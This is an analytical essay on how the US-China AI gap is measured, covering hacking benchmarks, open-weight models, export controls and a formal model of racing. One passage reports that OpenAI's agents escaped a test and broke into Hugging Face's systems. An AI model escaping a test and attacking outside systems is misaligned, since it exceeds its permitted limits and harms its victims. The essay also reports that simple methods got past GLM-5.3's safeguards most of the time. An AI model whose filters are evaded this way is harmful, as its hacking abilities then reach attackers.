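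The claim that GLM-5.3 was ahead comes from CyberGym, a test based on past software vulnerabilities. According to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), it scored 84.5 percent, against 83.8 for Anthropic's Mythos 5. Epoch AI had suspected in June that CyberGym was essentially saturated, so a lead of 0.7 points means very little. GLM-5.3 did less well on other security tests, as SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) notes. On ExploitBench, Z.ai reported 54.4 percent, a little below the 57.2 that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview, though Z.ai and CAISI may have used different settings.

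Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that GLM-5.3 is the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index and scores where the closed frontier stood six to seven months earlier. If Barry counts from the August announcement, that means January or February, before Mythos Preview. Yet Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, write that GLM-5.3 can build complete, working attacks on its own, the ability that made Mythos Preview notable. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, published by Epoch AI, also found that GLM-5.3 could produce working exploits under controlled conditions.

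These findings are compatible because one concerns an average and the other a threshold. GLM-5.3 can score well below Mythos Preview across dozens of tests and still be able to do the particular thing that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. The average gap suggested that there was still time to prepare in August, but if the threshold is the measure, that time ended when Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, less than five months after Mythos Preview's launch.

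The threshold date matters more to defenders because they need to know when the first downloadable model can do serious damage, whatever its average score on other tasks. The companies also based their decisions on what the models could do, and a lag in months could not have shown them whether a release was safe. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai chose a temporary delay, while OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

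Averages are more useful as a warning. K3's score of zero out of 41 in July gave no indication that another open-weight model would be building complete attacks a month later. The average progress through The Last Ones did at least show improvement, rising from step 11 for GLM-5.2 to step 17 for K3. Closed models have made the same kind of jump, going from zero to 100 percent on a task where a record of successes alone would have given no warning. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models compromised the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had never done so.

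The lag on Epoch AI's cyber index is longer than the four-month average that Epoch AI found for open models in general earlier in 2026. CAISI had found the reverse for GLM-5.2, which lagged less in hacking than overall. April's jump probably accounts for much of the difference. Any open model that scores below Mythos Preview in mid-August is at least four months behind, even if it scores only slightly lower, because the frontier had passed that model's level by April 7. The comparison therefore can't show whether open models are generally closer to the frontier in hacking than in other work.

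### Safeguards on or off

For the capability tests of GLM-5.2 and K3, the institutes switched off the filters that normally surround the American models. This comparison suits estimates of preparation time, which depend on how soon an ability that already exists somewhere will become available everywhere. It should not be used to estimate what a new open-weight model adds to the abilities of someone who can use only the public versions of closed models, because those versions normally have filters.

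An unapproved user may face a gap in the other direction. In a separate test with the American models' filters on, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, although it refused most of a set of openly malicious requests. Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time with simple methods that failed against Anthropic's protected models. An open model that trails by 30 points with all models' filters off could still be the most capable hacking tool an unapproved user can get. Adding more cyber tests to an index wouldn't reveal this, because the difference is in access.

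The published lags may also slightly overstate the gap they are meant to measure. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models and thinks it probably underestimated them a little. It also gave every model the same number of tokens, not the same amount of money. A full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so a tester could run V4 about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. If testers had the same amount to spend on each model and counted only its best run, V4 would look closer to the frontier than it does on its average, unless it stalled at the same step every time.

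## How gap numbers are used in arguments about racing and export controls

UK AISI publishes its estimate of the cyber lag to tell defenders how long they have to prepare. In Washington, people mostly quote such figures to argue about whether American companies can follow safety rules without falling behind and whether China should be allowed to buy advanced chips.

Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told a House hearing in April 2026 that China lagged by about seven months, according to AEI's *AI competition with China continues to heat up*. Chan gave Congress an estimate of "several months or more" in *Written testimony*. In August, Khanna (2026) wrote in *Khanna letter to Commerce on CAISI* that Chinese models were "potentially only 3-6 months behind". Mahmood's figure matches Epoch AI's average, and Khanna's matches DeepSeek's own estimate for V4, so Congress may have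 been hearing the same few measurements repeatedly.

### Three readings of Kimi K3

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a joint test of Kimi K3 by Britain's AISI and America's CAISI as proof that the model "remains behind America's leading frontier AI models". He added that the United States leads because it has the world's greatest innovators. K3 was behind on most measures, but the test is weak evidence about AI in general because it covered only hacking and its results were preliminary. AISI and CAISI also did not study why American models were ahead.

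They also gave no lag in months. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations nevertheless said they had found a lag of about six months in hacking, in his interview with Froman (2026), *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. He may have read this off CAISI's chart, which plots K3's rating against a trend line for American models. His own estimate of China's overall lag was six to eight months.

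Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) had reached a very different conclusion two weeks earlier, in a report titled *China has caught up in frontier AI*. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, Fedasiuk wrote that K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month lag and that the gap was now close to "a matter of weeks". Each estimate has some support, since K3 was about a month and a half behind on the Artificial Analysis index and about five months behind on Epoch AI's.

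Both men regard computing power as the key to the competition, although their estimates differ by about half a year. McGuire wants to cut Chinese developers off from American chips. Fedasiuk told Duncan, in *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test*, that if Chinese models keep improving, the race "will really be about deploying frontier capability not building it". In an August interview in Faster, Please!'s *FP Week in Review 46*, he argued that what matters is who can install computing power around the world.

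### One gap, opposite policies

Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called the gap "narrow and fragile" in *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026). Some people who agree that it is narrow want fewer rules for American companies, while others want tighter controls on chips. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* uses a small gap to argue that withholding chips doesn't preserve a lead. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* concludes that the competition is too close for either country to pull far ahead, which weakens the case for racing at all. Khanna wants CAISI to publish more of its tests of how Chinese models manipulate content, but those tests would be worth publishing whatever the size of the gap.

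People have drawn equally varied conclusions from a larger gap. According to Axios, policymakers "took comfort" in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. In *'It's a hurricane warning'*, Nickel and Miller (2026) wrote that the country had at most six to 12 months left to put guardrails in place.

Opposite policies can rest on the same gap because each one also depends on something that a benchmark index doesn't measure.

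### Too small a lead to slow down

David Sacks, an AI investor who co-chairs the president's science council, made this argument the day after K3's release. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that he pointed to K3's first place in front-end coding on Arena and its scores "at or near the frontier" elsewhere. He objected to bans on new data centres and to proposals for federal agencies to approve models before release, writing, "This is how you lose the AI race." Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed letting the government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests.

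Judging this argument requires knowing how far ahead American companies would be after the new rules slowed them down. That depends on the models they have built but not released, which no index includes, and on how much delay the rules would cause. A five-month lead would survive a two-week safety test but not a year-long one.

Rules that require a review before release can shrink the published gap without slowing development, because a company can keep training its next model while officials test the last one. Suppose an American company finishes a model on March 1 and releases it immediately, and a Chinese company matches it on August 1, five months later. If a review had held back the American model for six weeks, the published lag would have been three and a half months, even though both companies would have built the same models on the same dates. Duncan reports that officials delayed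 the latest American releases by several weeks in 2026.

Release delays still reduce the revenue that pays for later training. But Sacks' objection to data-centre bans is stronger than his objection to release reviews, because a shortage of data centres would slow training itself. His objection to the bans would be just as strong if K3 had scored badly.

### Spending a lead on safety

Some people who want more safety work want a larger lead first. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening chip controls and stopping Chinese companies from distilling American models. Anthropic thinks a close race would push companies to release models without prudent testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. McGuire similarly says a larger lead would provide the "time and space" to develop good regulations.

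The forward-looking lag is what matters here, and an index can provide part of that estimate. On Epoch AI's index, K3's lag was about four and a half months at Moonshot's estimated pace, so an American pause of that length would eliminate the lead.

That estimate is too rough for planning a pause. Given K3's margin of error alone, the gap could be from 2.8 to 7.8 points, or 2.4 to 6.8 months at Moonshot's pace. A three-month pause could therefore use up less than half of the lead or more than all of it. If American labs have stronger unreleased models, the lead would last longer.

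The calculation also assumes that Chinese developers would keep their pace while the Americans waited. Anthropic writes that Chinese companies have stayed close partly through large-scale distillation. If so, holding back new American models would give them less to copy, and a pause would shrink the American lead by less than the calculation suggests. The less distillation matters, the smaller this effect would be. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI said distillation couldn't explain K3's performance, and that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution took K3 as proof that China's capabilities were real.

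Anthropic's target is also hard to measure. The company describes the current American lead as "at least several months" and calls such estimates "necessarily uncertain". If testers can't agree whether a lead is two months or eight, they will have trouble saying when it has reached 12 months.

### The missing comparison for chip controls

Anthropic calls the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China "incredibly successful". According to AEI's *Our AI race with China*, Dmitri Alperovitch of the Silverado Policy Accelerator said at the April hearing that selling such chips to China was like selling rockets to the Soviet Union during the space race. But analysts said in Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China's burgeoning AI efforts* (2026) that K3 showed the limits of the controls. The Asia Society argues that the controls don't preserve a lead, because the gap has narrowed from an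 estimated 12 to 14 months to about two or three months.

Both sides need to know how large the gap would be without the controls:

effect of the controls = lag with them − lag without them.

The effect of export controls is the difference between the current gap and the gap that would exist without them, and an index estimates only the current gap. Suppose Chinese developers are seven months behind. The controls account for the whole lag if those developers would otherwise have caught up completely, and for none of it if they would have been seven months behind anyway. A shrinking gap doesn't show that the controls have no effect, because it might have shrunk faster with unrestricted sales.

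The starting point also affects how much the gap appears to have shrunk. Measuring from the May 2024 peak of about 14 months on Epoch AI's index makes the later narrowing look especially steep. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, starts from an even larger lead, the three years or more that some experts estimated when the first controls began in October 2022. Those estimates did not come from an index that anyone could recalculate today.

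The controls have also been inconsistent. In January 2026, the US government reopened a way for Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, while Congress grew more interested in restricting Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes these as mixed signals about US goals. In July, an official told lawmakers that very few chips had gone to China under the looser rules, Duncan reports.

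Evasion of export controls makes the results even harder to interpret. According to McGuire, the White House says that Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. If that is true, Moonshot got around the controls, and K3 doesn't show what a Chinese company could have built without those chips. McGuire sees this as a reason to tighten the controls. A critic could answer that some companies will get around any controls, so policymakers should judge them by how they work in practice.

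#### Models and factories

The gap between the best models may also not reflect the effect of a chip shortage. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* compares computing power to factory equipment. A company with few production lines can still build one excellent product, but it can't make many copies. Even American companies use only a fraction of their computing power to train their best models, so China could match those models and still be unable to serve as many users.

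K3 gave this view some support. Duncan reports that soon after the release, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers to preserve resources for existing ones. This isn't conclusive, since a company with about 300 employees might run short of chips in any country after a sudden success. The week before, SemiAnalysis had called Chinese developers "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier", according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. K3 made that forecast look doubtful but didn't quite refute it, because the model still fell short of Fable 5.

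Figures on chip production directly measure the shortage that export controls are meant to cause, which an index of test scores can't do. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Estimating the controls' effect would still require a comparison with a world without them, because unrestricted imports might have left Huawei with fewer customers and China with more chips.

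Tighter rules may not settle the argument. If the government restricts Chinese companies' remote use of chips and China's lag then grows, supporters should credit the restriction only after separating its effect from that of any crackdown on distillation.

### Open models close behind

Restricting a closed model may seem pointless if anyone can download a similar one a few months later. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that the United States can't use export controls to stop frontier AI from spreading. Sacks makes the related point that the rest of the world "won't play by our rules".

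This argument depends on when a downloadable model will reach a particular dangerous ability, which an average lag predicts poorly. *Red Lines*, a report on seven Chinese developers, recommends judging the risk by what their systems can do, "not just how far behind they are". Ten weeks before K3's release, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). K3's release did not prove him wrong, because the model never gained full control of a target on ExploitBench.

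It also matters what defenders can do before the open model arrives. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers, using Claude Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in one month than they did in all of 2025. Anthropic is describing the benefits of its own product, and the number of fixes doesn't show how many weaknesses remain. Less than five months passed between Mythos Preview's launch and the release of an open-weight model that could build complete attacks, but even one month of such fixes seems to have some value.

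Restrictions can also hinder defence. When attackers broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems in July, the guardrails on commercial AI tools blocked some of its defensive work, so it turned to a Chinese model, Duncan reports. The attackers were OpenAI's own agents, which had escaped a test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An open Chinese model therefore helped defend against a closed American one. The case is a better argument for giving trusted defenders easier access to closed models than for dropping restrictions for everyone.

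### Does a visible lead make developers more careful?

Anthropic and McGuire both assume that developers and governments take fewer precautions when a rival is close. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) gives the best-known formal model of this. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI doesn't cause a disaster.

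A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The number e, for enmity, measures how much the team minds losing. Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader is ahead by Δ in skill. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. That is worth doing if

s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or s > Δ/e.

The leader can therefore choose a safety level as high as Δ/e, capped at 1, without giving the follower a reason to undercut it. If e = 1, meaning each team considers losing as bad as a disaster, a lead of Δ = 0.3 allows a safety level of up to 0.3. If e = 0.5, the same lead allows up to 0.6.

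The model can also show what happens if the leader misjudges the gap. Suppose the true lead is 0.3, e is 1, and only the follower knows the truth:

| Lead the leader believes it has | Safety the leader chooses | Winner | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Leader | 90% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | Leader | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Follower, with safety just below 0.2 | just over 80% |

Understating a gap to create urgency can be dangerous, because a leader that underestimates its lead skimps on safety for no reason. It can also be dangerous to overstate the gap to reassure people, since a leader that thinks it is further ahead than it is gives the follower a chance to win by skimping even more.

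Armstrong and colleagues modeled an AI race and found that danger generally rises as teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own. Publishing capability indices could therefore add to the danger by giving teams this information. But the model assumes a single finish line, and Anthropic itself warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests there is one. The model also leaves out accidents that frighten the teams before the race ends.

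Events after K3's release give some support to both sides. The release made China look closer than it had for a long time, and Sacks responded by calling for fewer rules. But some people evidently feared an accident more than they feared China, at least for a while. Within two weeks, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework that could slow AI development, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of a "need to pace it". Axios reports that Altman also said the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause training.

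Consistent with the model, the signatories did not want their own companies to slow down alone, because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios and thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, both describe support from OpenAI, and thezvi adds that Anthropic endorsed the letter too. A company gives up much less by supporting a joint slowdown than by slowing down alone, so the endorsements are weak evidence of how either company would behave with a larger lead.

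Outsiders often can't tell whether an AI lab is acting out of caution or responding to competition. In 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman indefinitely postponed an open-weight model, citing safety. The Washington Times (2025) reported that some observers suspected Moonshot's release of Kimi K2 had influenced the decision.

Anthropic argues that Chinese developers are less careful, noting that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of last year. This evidence doesn't test the effect of a close race either. The low number may reflect pressure to catch up, but it could also reflect different laws, customers or budgets. A better test would track the same companies' safety practices as the gap widened and narrowed.

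### Who benefits from which number

Most people who publish or quote these figures have something at stake, but their incentives can conflict. A company that sells closed models wants customers to think it is far ahead. But it may want officials to think China is close if it is asking them to restrict chip exports or resisting rules that would slow it down. The Washington Times reports that OpenAI told senior US officials it was four to six months ahead of its competition, a modest lead that could serve either purpose.

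Interconnects argues that many people who shape the discussion have reasons to "depress the perceived capabilities" of the best open models. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have promoted the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings.

People on the other side have interests too. Chinese developers gain customers by appearing close to the frontier. Chow's article, which described the lead as shrinking from months to weeks, appeared in the South China Morning Post, which discloses that Alibaba owns it. Alibaba was one of the companies whose new models the newspaper was covering. Willison (2026) recounts in *Open letters about AI development* that Nvidia, which sells the chips that open models run on, signed a letter defending open weights along with more than 200 other companies.

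If the person quoting a gap figure stands to gain from it, that is a reason to check the figure but not to reject it. Statements against the speaker's commercial interest, such as Moonshot's admission that K3 trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, deserve somewhat more trust. For other statements, asking which models, tests and dates the figure is based on helps more than asking who is quoting it.

### The case for rough numbers

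Officials have to decide on chip licences and model releases before a perfect measure exists, and without indices they would rely on impressions, which have been much less accurate. From the New World's *How DC missed DeepSeek* reports that before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the accepted view in Washington was that China was two years behind. R1 was 34 days behind on Epoch AI's September 2026 scores. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) describes an earlier time when China was up to five years behind. A dispute over whether the gap is five months or eight is a considerable improvement on errors of that size.

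The estimates from the summer of 2026 also agree fairly well. Epoch AI's scores put K3 about five months behind, thezvi's median guess was six months, and McGuire's range was six to eight. UK AISI's range for open models in hacking was four to seven months. The Artificial Analysis index gave a much shorter lag, but it also ranked an American model first. Some of this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because commentators read the same indices and each other. Still, Epoch AI and UK AISI used different tests and methods.

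Whether a rough number is good enough depends on the decision. A hospital that needs a year to repair its software should start now, whether an open model with dangerous hacking abilities is two weeks or eight months away. But a government considering a three-month pause needs to know which estimate is closer.
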